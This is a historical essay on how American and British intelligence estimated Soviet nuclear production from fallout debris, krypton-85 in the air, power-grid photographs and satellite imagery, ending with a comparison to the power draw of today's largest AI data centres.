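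Better analysis of the calcium would have corrected the ore estimate, but it could not have shown when the test would happen. To learn that, the West needed to see the plants or talk to someone inside them, and it had no aircraft over the Urals and no known agent in the closed cities. Travellers' reports were a weak substitute. In the autumn of 1949, people returning from the Soviet Union told American interrogators about a rumoured atomic plant near Tashkent, behind an electrified fence 30 feet high. The Wilson Center identifies it as a factory for heavy water, which can replace graphite in a reactor. The CIA did not know that Kurchatov had chosen graphite for his plutonium reactor. It learned of the August test from radioactive debris in the air.

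## What did air samples and krypton-85 reveal?

An above-ground bomb test throws radioactive fission products into the air. These are the lighter atoms left when uranium or plutonium nuclei split, and the wind can carry them for thousands of kilometres. Detecting them shows that a country has exploded a bomb. A reprocessing plant releases krypton-85, a radioactive gas, as it extracts plutonium. This gas gives an idea of how much plutonium a country has made, even if it has never tested a bomb.

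The United States sampled foreign air before the Soviet Union had a reactor. Towards the end of the Second World War, American aircraft collected air over Germany so that scientists could check it for radioactive xenon, another fission product (Schoeppner, 2018, *Remote detection of undeclared reprocessing*).

### The flight of 3 September 1949

By 1949 the US Air Force was flying weather aircraft near the Soviet Union with paper filters exposed to the outside air. On 3 September one of these aircraft, a converted B-29 bomber flying from Japan to Alaska, brought back a filter with more radioactivity than natural sources could explain. EBSCO's *Atomic Explosion in the USSR* places the reading off the coast of Siberia. The Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb in Kazakhstan five days earlier.

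Soviet security on the ground had been as tight as usual. According to Invention & Technology's *How To Detect An Atomic Bomb*, Beria telephoned Stalin with the news straight after the explosion and was crestfallen to learn that Stalin had already heard from his own man at the site. But security could not stop the debris from drifting out of Kazakhstan.

On 9 September Hillenkoetter, the CIA's director, sent President Truman a memorandum reporting "an abnormal radio-active contamination" in the North Pacific. According to Foreign Policy, this was the first sign of the Soviet bomb to reach the president, though intelligence officials were not yet sure what they had found. The National Security Archive first published the memorandum 70 years later, in *Newly Declassified Documents Trace Beginnings of Superpower Nuclear Arms Race* (2019).

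### How the debris gave a date

Fission produces a mixture of radioactive isotopes in known proportions, and each isotope decays at its own fixed rate. Short-lived isotopes disappear first, so analysts can work out the mixture's age from its composition.

Chemists compare two isotopes because a filter catches only a tiny, unknown fraction of the cloud. That fraction affects both isotopes equally and cancels out of their ratio. If R(0) is the ratio of their radioactivity just after the explosion, the ratio after a time t is:

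R(t) = R(0) × e^(−(λ1 − λ2)t)

Here λ1 and λ2 are the decay rates of the two isotopes, each equal to 0.693 divided by the isotope's half-life. For example, barium-140 has a half-life of 12.75 days and cerium-144 has one of about 285 days, so λ1 − λ2 is about 0.052 per day. If the ratio has fallen to 60 per cent of its starting value, the debris is about ten days old (0.51 / 0.052). These numbers are illustrative, not the measurements of 1949.

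The same method can distinguish a bomb from a leaking reactor. An explosion creates all its fission products in about a millionth of a second, so every pair of isotopes gives the same age. A reactor produces them over weeks or months, and the short-lived ones decay while the long-lived ones accumulate, so different pairs would give conflicting ages.

The Air Force concluded that the explosion had happened between 26 and 29 August, somewhere in Asia between the 35th and 170th meridians east. The four-day window included the correct date, but the area stretched from around Moscow's longitude almost to the Bering Sea.

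### How officials became convinced

Other aircraft collected more samples from the cloud, and US Navy scientists found fission products in rainwater. The Air Force asked a panel of outside experts, led by Vannevar Bush and including Oppenheimer, to review the analysis. The panel met on 19 September and agreed that the debris came from an atomic explosion.

Four days later Truman announced evidence of an atomic explosion in the Soviet Union "within recent weeks" (Truman 1949, *Statement by President Truman in Response to First Soviet Nuclear Test*). He gave no exact date or place and, as Burr (2009) points out, did not explain how the United States had detected the test.

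The White House wanted to announce the test before the Soviet government could boast about it, according to History News Network. The announcement shocked the Soviets, who had no idea that the Americans could isolate and identify the traces of a nuclear explosion. It also revealed that the Americans could detect a test, though not how.

The debris disproved the CIA's forecast that a Soviet bomb was impossible before mid-1950. According to Bukharin, analysing debris became the main American method of following Soviet weapon design during the 1950s and 1960s. American scientists could work out a bomb's yield, materials, efficiency and some of its design by comparing Soviet debris with debris from their own tests.

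This source of information was mostly lost after 1963, when the two countries agreed by treaty to test only underground. American intelligence acknowledged in a 1965 estimate that its assessment of Soviet weapon technology still rested almost entirely on tests held up to 1962. Some underground tests leaked radioactive gas, but Soviet engineers later learned to reduce the leaks.

### The Green Run

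A test showed that the Soviet Union could make a bomb, but not how many more it could build. To estimate that number, the Americans and British needed to know how much plutonium the Soviet plants were producing. They began looking for a signature that would escape a reprocessing plant and travel far.

In 1949 the Americans released radioactive material from Hanford to test what they could detect. Schoeppner describes two of these trials, which were part of an Anglo-American intelligence effort that lasted from 1945 to 1958. Operation Bluenose tested the detection of krypton-85. The better-known Green Run, in December 1949, released several radioactive products, above all iodine-131.

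"Green" meant that the fuel was fresh from the reactor. Iodine-131 has a half-life of eight days, so very little survived Hanford's usual cooling period. About one part in 180 remains after 60 days, and one part in 2,400 after 90. For the Green Run, the operators dissolved fuel that had cooled for only about 16 days, when a quarter of the iodine remained. Soviet operators in a hurry for plutonium might have done the same.

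Iodine settles on plants, and animals that graze on them store it in their thyroid glands. People can take it in through the animals' milk. Residents around Hanford did not learn of the release until 1986, when the government made the site's historical records public.

The iodine was a poor signature because a plant can catch much of it with filters, rain washes it out of the air, and an operator who waits a few months has almost none left to release. Krypton-85 has none of these disadvantages.

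### Why krypton-85 escapes

Krypton-85 is also a fission product, and it stays inside reactor fuel because the fuel is solid and sealed in metal. In 1979, American power reactors leaked only about 0.2 per cent of the krypton-85 they produced, according to *Quantities of Fissile Materials in US and Soviet Nuclear Weapons Arsenals* (von Hippel, Albright and Levi, 1986). The rest can escape only when somebody opens and dissolves the fuel.

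Dissolving the fuel releases almost all of the krypton-85. Krypton is an unreactive gas, so the chemicals in a reprocessing plant do not capture it. By Schoeppner's figures, a batch of fuel containing 8 kilograms of plutonium also holds about 7.5 grams of krypton-85, all of which normally goes up the plant's chimney. The same batch holds 310 grams of radioactive caesium-137, but the filters let through only about three billionths of it.

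A plant could trap the krypton by cooling its waste gas until the krypton condenses. In trials this method has caught 99 per cent or more of the krypton, but ozone can build up in the equipment and explode. Other methods use solvents or absorbent solids, but nobody has used them at the scale of a reprocessing plant. Schoeppner thinks any system at a secret plant would be a prototype, liable to slow the plant down or release a large amount of gas by accident.

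The Soviet Union trapped some of its krypton-85. Von Hippel and colleagues found a 1982 press release from an American laboratory that gave the Soviet selling price as about $300 a curie, compared with $70 in the United States. They assumed that the Soviets trapped a negligible amount, as the Americans did. This assumption is a weak point in their method, because any krypton-85 the Soviets kept would have made Soviet plutonium production look smaller.

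Once krypton-85 is in the air, only radioactive decay removes it, and its half-life of almost 11 years gives it time to spread everywhere. Winds carry it around the globe in a few weeks and across the equator in about a year, so scientists can estimate the total in the atmosphere from samples taken far from the country that released it. Computing produces no comparable gas, so nobody can measure the world's AI training this way.

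### The sampling flights

The British began collecting krypton-85 from the air in Operation Nomination, later renamed the Music Programme. They fitted Canberra bombers with compressors that forced air into pressure bottles in the bomb bay. After each flight the bottles went back to Britain for analysis.

The crews usually flew above 6 kilometres. Gas from the ground takes about a week to rise that far and mixes with the surrounding air on the way, so a high sample depends less on whether a nearby plant was working that day. New releases were also easy to measure in the early years because the atmosphere contained hardly any krypton-85 before industrial reprocessing began in 1944.

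Schoeppner writes that the aircraft were based in Australia and flew over the Soviet Union. The Canberra's range was about 5,800 kilometres, too short to reach Soviet territory from Australia and return. The crews must have used other airfields as well, or collected some of their samples elsewhere. Either would have worked, because krypton-85 spreads so widely that the crews could measure it without flying over the plutonium plants.

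The programme ended in 1958, when the two governments concluded that the Soviet Union had enough weapons for almost any war plan. But British aircraft and American U-2s kept taking samples into the 1960s, and the Americans put equipment in consulates and other buildings abroad.

### From krypton to kilograms

In the 1980s von Hippel, Albright and Levi, three physicists at Princeton University and the Federation of American Scientists, worked out a Soviet plutonium total from published measurements. They wanted to know whether the superpowers could verify a treaty to stop making fissile material. How serious any cheating was would depend on how much material each side already had, and the Soviet government had published no figures.

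Researchers used krypton-85 measurements taken on voyages up and down the Atlantic between 1964 and 1983. Most of the accurate published data came from Europe, where krypton-85 from the British and French reprocessing plants could more than double the concentration in the air hundreds of kilometres downwind.

Their method starts from a simple balance:

change in the atmosphere's krypton-85 = releases − decay

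The change and the decay are measurable, so the equation gives the releases:

releases = change + decay

About 1/15.5 of the krypton-85 decays each year, because the average lifetime of a krypton-85 atom is 15.5 years (the half-life divided by 0.693). The amount that decays over T years is therefore roughly the average amount in the atmosphere multiplied by T / 15.5.

The years 1981 through 1983 are a convenient example. The amounts are in millions of curies, and one curie is 37 billion radioactive decays a second.

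| Step | Million curies |
|---|---|
| Increase in the atmosphere | 5.6 |
| Decay during the three years | 13.4 |
| Total releases (5.6 + 13.4) | 19.0 |
| Known releases outside the Soviet Union | about 11 |
| Remainder | about 8 |

The decay of krypton-85 was more than twice the increase in the atmosphere. The atmosphere held an average of about 69 million curies during these three years, and krypton-85 has a mean lifetime of 15.5 years, so about 13.4 million curies decayed (69 × 3 / 15.5). Anyone who looked only at the rising concentration would have missed most of the releases.

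To convert the remainder into plutonium, the physicists needed to know how much krypton-85 comes with each gram. Splitting a gram of uranium-235 produces 0.405 curies of krypton-85, and splitting a gram of plutonium-239 produces 0.177. To make one gram of weapon-grade plutonium, a production reactor splits about 1.09 grams of uranium-235 and 0.12 grams of plutonium-239. The result is 0.46 curies (1.09 × 0.405 + 0.12 × 0.177), which falls to 0.43 if the fuel waits a year before reprocessing. (At one point their text has 0.43 million curies per gram, which is a misprint.)

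At 0.43 curies per gram, 8 million curies corresponds to about 18,600 kilograms of plutonium, or 6,200 kilograms a year.

### No more than about 140 tonnes

Von Hippel and colleagues estimated that the world had released 144.8 million curies of krypton-85 by the end of 1983. They attributed about 86 million to nuclear tests and to plants outside the Soviet Union. The remaining 59 million corresponded to 140 tonnes of weapon-grade plutonium, give or take 25.

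Most of the uncertainty in the Soviet figure comes from subtracting the American, British and French figures from the world total, because any error in those figures carries over into the result. The world total was uncertain by about 3 per cent, but the Soviet remainder was uncertain by about 17 per cent.

They estimated many of these releases from the heat that each country's reactors had produced, and compared the results with published measurements where they could. The figures agreed well for the American plant at Savannah River and the British one at Sellafield, but the French plant at La Hague reported releases about 50 per cent higher than the fuel could explain. The French government never answered repeated requests for an explanation. However, the discrepancy was less than a million curies of krypton-85, which corresponds to about two tonnes of plutonium.

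The 140 tonnes is an upper bound because it assumes all the Soviet krypton came from making weapon-grade plutonium. Some must have come from the fuel of submarines, research reactors and power stations. The same assumption gave 110 tonnes for the United States, compared with about 90 based on better information. If Soviet reprocessing involved a similar mixture of fuel, the Soviet figure would have been about 115 tonnes (140 × 90 / 110). This is only a rough estimate because nobody outside the Soviet Union knew the actual mixture.

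The production rate may have been more useful than the total. Between mid-1972 and the end of 1983, the remainder implied 7.4 tonnes a year, plus or minus 2.8, comparable to the American peak of the early 1960s. The United States had since cut production sharply, but the Soviet Union apparently had not.

The published data were almost useless for the Soviet programme's early years. The estimate of Soviet releases up to mid-1958 was zero, with an uncertainty of 3.3 million curies. With an uncertainty that large, the production of 7.7 tonnes of plutonium could have gone undetected, and the Soviet Union had by then been making plutonium for a decade. The Soviet contribution was clear only by 1965. American and British intelligence may have done better in the 1950s, because they had high-altitude samples and knew exactly what Hanford was releasing.

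### What krypton-85 could not reveal

Measuring krypton-85 reveals nothing about enriched uranium, because enrichment plants sort uranium atoms without splitting them and so produce none of the gas. In an earlier article for Scientific American, the same three physicists wrote that public information gave no indication of the Soviet stock of weapon-grade uranium. In a 1954 estimate quoted by Bukharin, American intelligence called the lack of evidence on enrichment "one of the most serious gaps" in its knowledge of the Soviet programme. Analysts later tried to fill this gap by estimating how much electricity the plants used.

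A worldwide total also cannot show where a plant is. To find one, someone has to sample its gas before the wind dilutes it too much. *Noble Gas Atmospheric Monitoring at Reprocessing Facilities* (Nakhleh, Perry and colleagues, 1997), which is about monitoring known plants, sets aside the search for hidden ones as a "very difficult problem".

Detecting plutonium separation is easier when the plant's location is already known. At 700 metres from a German plant at Karlsruhe, scientists could detect the separation of as little as 2 grams of plutonium a week. At 130 kilometres, the minimum was about 1,000 grams. In the mid- to late 1990s, Russian intelligence installed CIA equipment in the Russian embassy in Pyongyang to monitor North Korea's reprocessing plant at Yongbyon, about 100 kilometres away. The equipment probably measured krypton-85. Schoeppner estimates that a detector in Pyongyang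 would detect the gas on only about 15 per cent of the days on which the plant released it, because the wind usually blows elsewhere.

A secret plant may have no visible features to help inspectors decide where to put a detector. A conventional plant has thick concrete walls, which a satellite might photograph during construction. But a state could instead adapt an ordinary factory, using steel tanks from the dairy, wine or oil industry. One design study suggested that such a plant could separate 8 kilograms of plutonium a week. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, calls 8 kilograms of plutonium a "significant quantity", roughly the amount needed for one bomb.

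A fixed network of krypton-85 detectors would need hundreds of stations in Europe alone. The gas has been accumulating in the air for decades, so the plume from a small plant becomes undetectable within a few hundred kilometres. The treaty banning nuclear tests relies on 40 stations worldwide to detect radioactive xenon from an explosion. Xenon is easy to distinguish because the relevant isotopes decay quickly and little remains in the air.

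Schoeppner suggests taking air samples at random places instead. A plant that separates one significant quantity a month produces a detectable plume covering about 23,000 square kilometres on average. In a search area of 10 million square kilometres, roughly the size of China or the United States, each sample has a 0.23 per cent chance of landing in the plume. About 1,000 samples, or 33 a day for a month, give a 90 per cent chance of at least one detection (ln 0.1 / ln 0.9977). Schoeppner's own estimate is about 50 a day for a region where the background varies moderately. Detecting a plant that separates one significant quantity a year would require about 150 samples a day.

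Background krypton-85 is the main reason for these numbers. In the Northern Hemisphere, the ground-level concentration of the gas rose about fortyfold between 1955 and the end of 1983, and the worldwide total did not level off until around 2005. Civilian reprocessing, mostly in France and Britain, has released much of the later gas. If all countries stopped releasing it, inspectors would need 90 per cent fewer samples after 30 years.

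Whether 50 samples a day is practical depends on what governments will pay for. Two years before Schoeppner's report, Schoeppner and Glaser were less optimistic in *Present and future potential of krypton-85 for the detection of clandestine reprocessing*. They concluded that only plants separating at least one significant quantity a week have a chance of being detected at a feasible cost. The Soviet Union of the 1970s was separating about 18 a week, or 7.4 tonnes a year, but a state that wanted only a few bombs could stay far below the threshold.

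## Could Soviet bomb production be read from power lines and photographs?

Western analysts could not estimate Soviet production of enriched uranium from krypton-85, so they looked at electricity supply instead. A diffusion plant's output is proportional to the power it uses, so the CIA could in principle calculate how much uranium-235 a Soviet plant made if it knew how much electricity the plant received.

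Two CIA groups tried this in the 1950s. Economists estimated how much electricity a region generated, then subtracted what its towns and ordinary industries used to find how much the atomic plants used. Charles Reeves, an engineer who had controlled the flow of power around Boston for the Boston Edison Company, instead traced the power stations and transmission lines near each site. CIA managers doubted that the two methods, even together, would ever produce reliable figures.

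### The control room in Sverdlovsk

Reeves was studying three sites in the Urals, which the CIA named after nearby towns. Kyshtym (the closed city of Ozersk) made plutonium, Verkh-Neyvinsk (Novouralsk) had a gaseous diffusion plant, and Nizhnyaya Tura (Lesnoy) had an atomic complex whose purpose the CIA did not know. The Soviet government treated the region's electricity supply as secret, and censors checked every article about it. The CIA's only serious accounts of the whole network were two 1944 intelligence reports intended for the German general staff.

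In the July 1958 issue of *Ogonëk*, a popular Soviet magazine, Reeves found a photograph of the Sverdlovsk control room for the Urals power grid. A diagram filled one wall, with rectangular boards for the power stations and substations and lines connecting them. Censors had taped over the names and meters, and the magazine had cropped the picture. In *The Decryption of a Picture*, Lowenhaupt recalls badgering Reeves for days to try to read it anyway.

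At first neither man knew whether the diagram covered the whole of the Urals or only the Sverdlovsk area, which way was north, or whether the dots on the boards were generators, transformers or switches. If the dots on a substation's board were transformers, Reeves could count them to estimate the power passing through. If they were switches, he would have to calculate the power from the lines that reached the substation and the generators that fed those lines.

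Reeves first identified a very long board in the lower left corner as the Kama hydroelectric station near Perm, because he recognised its pattern of lines from a Soviet trade journal. Soviet publications also mentioned two 220-kilovolt lines from Kama to a "South Substation" serving Sverdlovsk, where they met a line from the South Urals power station. He identified several more boards by following these lines across the photograph.

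Reeves then checked his reading against what visitors had seen. A British delegation had toured two Urals power stations in 1957 and found five generators at one and eight at the other. The boards he had matched to these stations appeared to show five and eight generator symbols. He concluded that the diagram covered the whole Urals network, with north to the left and south to the right.

He spent three months filling in the remaining detail and two more working out what it implied. By his own later count, he used 103 references from Soviet newspapers and technical journals, 4 reports by visiting delegations, 11 accounts from returned prisoners of war and about 25 local photographs. He also found another copy of the *Ogonëk* picture, cropped slightly higher up, which let him infer a substation at Verkh-Neyvinsk that the first copy had cut off.

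Some of the best evidence came from balloons with cameras that the United States had let drift across the Soviet Union. Photographs from the balloons it recovered showed the strips that builders had cleared through the forest for power lines. Reeves had not known where South Substation was to within 20 miles, and had even considered that the name might be a cover for the substation at the enrichment plant. A cleared strip west of Sverdlovsk proved that South Substation was well to the south of the city, far from the plant. The width of another strip indicated how many lines ran along it.

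The Soviet technical press reported that two 220-kilovolt lines ran from Nizhnyaya Tura to Sverdlovsk, but the photograph showed only one reaching South Substation from the north. A book published for the fortieth anniversary of electric power in the Urals gave the first line's length as 102 miles. Reeves measured 102 miles along the railway from Nizhnyaya Tura and ended up at Verkh-Neyvinsk. Both lines went to the enrichment plant there, and only one continued to Sverdlovsk.

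Reeves eventually counted ten lines into Verkh-Neyvinsk, three at 220 kilovolts and seven at 110. Engineers can calculate how power divides among the lines of a network, so he could now estimate how much of the region's generation went to each site. In April 1959 he put Verkh-Neyvinsk at 1,000 megawatts, plus or minus 15 per cent. He estimated 150 megawatts for the plutonium site at Kyshtym, plus or minus 30 per cent, and up to 100 for Nizhnyaya Tura.

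That July an American U-2 spy plane photographed Verkh-Neyvinsk and Nizhnyaya Tura, but clouds hid Kyshtym. The substations at Verkh-Neyvinsk were much as Reeves had deduced. The symbols nearest the transmission lines did stand for switches, so he had been right to calculate from lines and generators. After studying the photographs in detail, analysts concluded that his estimate of 1,000 megawatts was only about 10 per cent too high, which means the plant drew roughly 910. Their figure was also an estimate, because an aerial photograph cannot measure the current in a line, but it came from different evidence and was within the margin of error he had given.

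### A fur hat from Tomsk

The U-2's best photographs covered a strip only five miles wide, so analysts had to know where to send it before it could confirm what a site contained. In *Mission to Birch Woods*, Lowenhaupt describes how he chose a target near the Siberian city of Tomsk in 1957, when the CIA had an analysis of a fur hat and three reports from former residents.

The most useful report came from a German prisoner of war who had worked as a tailor north of the city. He said that in the spring of 1949 about 12,000 prisoners had passed through a nearby camp's delousing station in eight days, then gone to work in a fenced-off area. His Russian supervisor had told him the site would be an atomic plant.

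The hat came from an ethnic German who had recently lived in Tomsk. American laboratories found 50 parts per billion of uranium on its surface, with a slightly higher proportion of uranium-235 than in natural uranium. They found no uranium-236, which forms when uranium absorbs neutrons in a reactor or an explosion, so the uranium probably came from an enrichment plant.

Lowenhaupt centred the target on the place where the tailor had seen the prisoners go to work, and a U-2 photographed it on 21 August 1957. The tailor had been right about the site, which covered about 40 square miles and had reactors, an unfinished plutonium separation plant and a diffusion plant with four working buildings and a fifth under construction. The diffusion plant was about one-sixth the size of Oak Ridge's, which by then drew about 2,000 megawatts. If power use was proportional to size, the Soviet plant would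 have drawn about 330 megawatts. The photographs could not show when each part had started working, but the CIA learned much of that the following spring from a defector who had helped to build the site.

### The film at Geneva

Soviet publicity sometimes helped the analysts too. In September 1958 the Soviet delegation to an atomic energy conference in Geneva showed a film about a new nuclear power station "somewhere in Siberia". Lowenhaupt writes in *Somewhere in Siberia* that the station looked very much like the reactor area in the Tomsk photographs. American engineers photographed the screen with high-speed film because the Russians did not intend to give them a copy.

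The delegation said the first unit generated 100 megawatts of electricity at an efficiency of 22 per cent, which implies about 455 megawatts of heat (100 / 0.22). Lowenhaupt counted four cooling towers and took one to be a spare. Each tower could remove at least 200 megawatts of heat, so he thought the true efficiency was nearer 15 per cent. That would put the reactor's heat at about 670 megawatts. A reactor's plutonium production is proportional to its heat, so the reactor could have been making almost 50 per cent more plutonium than the official efficiency implied.

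His colleague Frank McKeon counted 2,100 fuel rod positions on the control panels. He worked out the core's height, about 24 feet, from a gauge that measured how far the control rods moved. Photographic analysts put the core's width at 37 feet and the spacing of the rods at about eight and a half inches, close to the eight inches they expected in a graphite reactor fuelled with natural uranium. These estimates supported the view that the "power station" was chiefly a plutonium plant.

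### Every production centre by 1965

American satellites began routine surveillance of the Soviet Union in 1961, according to Scientific American. The first were the CORONA series, which took photographs on film and dropped the film to Earth in capsules. They could cover far more ground than a U-2 and carried no pilot for Soviet forces to shoot down.

The CIA and its partner agencies needed several years to find all the plants. NonPro Archive's *The Soviet Nuclear Program* (2023) summarises an American estimate from about 1961 that listed two diffusion plants as identified and a third, near Lake Baikal, as probable. The third plant, at Angarsk, had been producing enriched uranium since 1957. Bukharin finds that American intelligence had correctly identified every Soviet centre that produced fissile material by 1965. It may have missed factories and institutes in Moscow and other large cities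 that worked on the non-nuclear parts of weapons, because these had no distinctive signature.

This success affected American policy. Early American proposals for a ban on making fissile material for weapons would have let each country's inspectors roam the other's territory. The Soviet Union refused, and the United States dropped the demand in 1969. Scientific American attributes the change partly to the American government's confidence that satellites would detect any large secret plant.

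### From megawatts to kilograms

Analysts who knew a plant's power still had to convert it into kilograms of uranium. To do this they used separative work, which depends on how much uranium goes in and comes out and how enriched each batch is. The type of machine makes no difference. Engineers first give each kilogram of uranium a value according to its fraction of uranium-235, x:

V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

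The separative work is the total value of what comes out minus the value of what went in:

separative work = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f)

P, W and F are the masses of the enriched product, the depleted waste (called tails) and the original feed, and p, w and f are the fractions of uranium-235 in each. If the masses are in kilograms, the answer is in separative work units, or SWU.

Podvig (2011), in *History of Highly Enriched Uranium Production in Russia*, assumes that the Soviet plants used uranium recovered from plutonium production, with 0.667 per cent uranium-235, and left tails with 0.265 per cent. On those figures, producing one kilogram of 90 per cent enriched uranium requires about 223 kilograms of feed and leaves 222 kilograms of tails. It takes about 211 separative work units (1 × 1.758 + 222.2 × 5.899 − 223.2 × 4.937).

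A plant's yearly output then follows from its power:

output in SWU = power × hours / energy per SWU

Enriching uranium by gaseous diffusion is usually estimated to take about 2,400 kilowatt-hours of electricity per separative work unit (SWU), compared with about 50 for modern centrifuges. American production peaked at about 80 tonnes of weapon-grade uranium a year in the early 1960s. At 211 SWU per kilogram, diffusion plants would have needed about 4,600 megawatts to produce that much. That total is plausible, because the United States had three diffusion plants and Oak Ridge alone drew about 2,000 megawatts in the late 1950s.

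The Soviet conversion from diffusion to centrifuges gives a rough check on the centrifuge figure. According to Bukharin (2004), in *Understanding Russia's Uranium Enrichment Complex*, electricity use fell about tenfold while capacity doubled or tripled, so each SWU took 20 to 30 times less electricity. If diffusion took 2,400 kilowatt-hours per SWU, centrifuges would have taken 80 to 120, so 50 is probably too low for the early machines.

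A plant that draws 1,000 megawatts all year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours. The two methods would produce very different amounts from it:

| | Diffusion (2,400 kWh per SWU) | Centrifuges (50 kWh per SWU) |
|---|---|---|
| Separative work a year | 3.65 million SWU | 175 million SWU |
| Weapon-grade uranium a year | 17 tonnes | 830 tonnes |

No country would have built the centrifuge plant in the table, because 175 million SWU is more than four times the world's enrichment capacity in the early 2000s. A state is more likely to want centrifuges that match the diffusion plant's 3.65 million SWU with less power. They could do so with about 21 megawatts, slightly less than the Army's planners had expected the town of Oak Ridge to use in 1945.

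### The right power and the wrong output

Even the 17 tonnes for diffusion is probably far too high for Verkh-Neyvinsk, because it depends on Soviet machines having been as efficient as American ones. Podvig puts the plant's capacity at 0.9 million SWU a year at the end of 1957 and about 1.8 million in 1962, after engineers upgraded it. At 211 SWU per kilogram, that is about 4 tonnes a year at the earlier date and 9 at the later one.

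If the plant drew 910 megawatts throughout this period, it used between 4,400 and 8,900 kilowatt-hours per SWU, roughly two to four times the American figure. These numbers are approximate because some of the power may have gone to other parts of the site, demand may have changed by 1962, and Podvig had to reconstruct the capacities from Russian accounts of the plant. Even so, an analyst could have estimated the plant's power use to within 10 per cent and still overestimated its output several times over.

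American analysts knew about this weakness. Bukharin reports that in 1965 they had reasonably accurate figures for the diffusion plants' power use but were very uncertain about the plants' efficiency, and therefore about their production. An outsider who knows how much power a data centre uses is similarly uncertain about algorithmic efficiency, the amount of AI capability a given amount of computation yields.

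Their totals could still be fairly accurate. Their estimate from about 1961 was that the Soviet Union had made the equivalent of 76 tonnes of weapon-grade uranium by the middle of that year. If capacity grew steadily between the dates Podvig gives, the Soviet plants had done about 13 million SWU by then, enough for some 60 tonnes. The American figure would then have been about a quarter too high.

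US analysts had the same difficulty with China, where they could photograph a diffusion plant at Lanzhou. In July 1963, *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 13–2–63* (1963) concluded that the plant could probably not produce weapon-grade uranium before 1966, even under the most favourable conditions. China tested a uranium-235 bomb in October 1964.

### Centrifuges in the old buildings

American intelligence's most serious mistake about Soviet enrichment was about the method. Bukharin recounts that on 16 July 1964 it judged significant Soviet production by centrifuge "unlikely". The analysts reasoned that the Soviet Union already had a very large diffusion complex.

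By then, centrifuges had been running at Verkh-Neyvinsk for seven years. A pilot plant with 2,435 of them started in 1957, in a building that had housed the site's first diffusion plant. It was already working when the U-2 took the photographs that confirmed Reeves's estimate.

The Soviet government approved a full-scale centrifuge plant for the site in August 1960. Its completion date is uncertain. Bukharin writes that it started up in three phases between 1962 and 1964, while Podvig dates the phases to 1964 through 1966. *From Centrifuges to Batteries and 3D Printers*, from the Russian state nuclear company Rosatom, says the first commercial cascade began work in 1964. By any of these accounts, the Soviet Union was completing or starting up an industrial centrifuge plant in the year of the American estimate.

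By Podvig's figures, the new plant increased the site's capacity by about 40 per cent, or 0.72 million SWU a year. At 50 to 120 kilowatt-hours per SWU, it would have needed only 4 to 10 megawatts. Reeves's estimate for the whole site had been remarkably good, but it was still about 90 megawatts too high. With an error that large, an analyst could not have detected an increase of 10 megawatts, even by repeating his work exactly.

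Photographs were little help, because Soviet engineers could put centrifuges in buildings that analysts had already identified as something else in satellite photographs. They stacked the machines in layers to fit very large numbers of them into the old diffusion halls. A CORONA satellite photographed the enrichment plant at Zelenogorsk in May 1970. According to Podvig, one building there, officially a "chemical purification plant", had contained centrifuges since 1964, and by 1970 those centrifuges provided about a third of the site's capacity.

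Soviet officials also tried to hide their interest in centrifuges. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer who had worked on the machines in the Soviet Union after the war, went home and patented a design in the West. Nikolai Sinev, the chief Soviet centrifuge designer of the 1950s, regarded this as plagiarism, but he recalled that officials chose not to protest because a complaint would have revealed their interest. Another participant complained bitterly that secrecy had also prevented the Soviet Union from patenting its own design abroad.

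According to Burr, American officials had recognised in 1959 and 1960 that centrifuges could help more countries acquire nuclear weapons. In a letter to the White House, the Atomic Energy Commission (1965) referred to a report on this danger that it had sent there on 16 July 1964. Intelligence analysts issued their estimate dismissing large-scale Soviet use of centrifuges the same day. In September 1969 a top-secret American document still treated Soviet work on centrifuges as speculative, according to NonPro Archive's *Soviet Nuclear Program* (2023).

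As the Soviet Union replaced its remaining diffusion machines, electricity use became an even worse guide to production. The plants' power use fell tenfold while their capacity doubled or tripled. An analyst who assumed that they still used diffusion would have concluded from the fall in power use that production had collapsed.

### Natanz and Fordow

Centrifuges also made small secret plants much more practical. Diffusion was economical only on a very large scale, and *Market Power in Uranium Enrichment* gives this as one reason states without nuclear weapons had stayed out of enrichment. Centrifuge plants can be far smaller and still compete commercially.

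The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium as a significant quantity. Making that much in a year takes about 5,300 SWU. At 50 kilowatt-hours per SWU, this requires an average of 30 kilowatts, less than a third of what a single rack of 72 Nvidia GPUs draws. Less efficient machines, ventilation and lighting would increase the plant's demand, but it would still be tiny compared with Verkh-Neyvinsk's.

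A 1985 Scientific American article called centrifuge plants the least conspicuous way to make fissile material and warned that satellite photographs alone might not be enough to identify one. It predicted that intelligence agencies would instead notice the machines being made and installed, since a plant producing five tonnes a year would need about 100,000 of them. But five tonnes is 200 times the IAEA's significant quantity, so a state that wanted only a few bombs would need far fewer machines.

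Iran built two centrifuge plants before it declared them. The larger, at Natanz, had underground halls designed for about 50,000 centrifuges. An Iranian opposition group in exile revealed the site in August 2002. *A Conundrum for Russia* (Khlopkov and Lata, 2003) dates the news of an Iranian enrichment plant to that September and calls it an unpleasant surprise for Moscow. Mohamed ElBaradei, head of the IAEA, visited Iran in February 2003 and confirmed that construction was well advanced.

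The second plant, Fordow, was in tunnels under a mountain near Qom and had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, only slightly more than the Soviet pilot plant of 1957. Iran disclosed it to the IAEA in September 2009. A few days later the leaders of the United States, Britain and France said they already knew about it. According to American officials, their intelligence agencies had been watching the site for years.

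If each of Fordow's machines did about one SWU a year, the plant would have needed roughly 17 kilowatts at the modern rate of 50 kilowatt-hours per SWU. Iran's early centrifuges were less efficient, but even at ten times that rate they would have drawn only about 170 kilowatts. Satellites could photograph the tunnel entrances, but an analyst could not have worked out what was inside from such low power use.

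## How big is a frontier AI programme by the same measures?

The largest AI data centres each draw about three times as much electricity as wartime Oak Ridge did, although they use a much smaller share of the national supply. Three American campuses lead Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, a ranking updated in November:

- **New Carlisle, Indiana.** Amazon owns the chips and Anthropic uses them, according to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*.
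- **Colossus 2, Memphis, Tennessee.** Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists the owner as SpaceXAI, the new name of Elon Musk's xAI. Anthropic and the software company Cursor also use the chips.
- **Stargate Abilene, Texas.** Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*.

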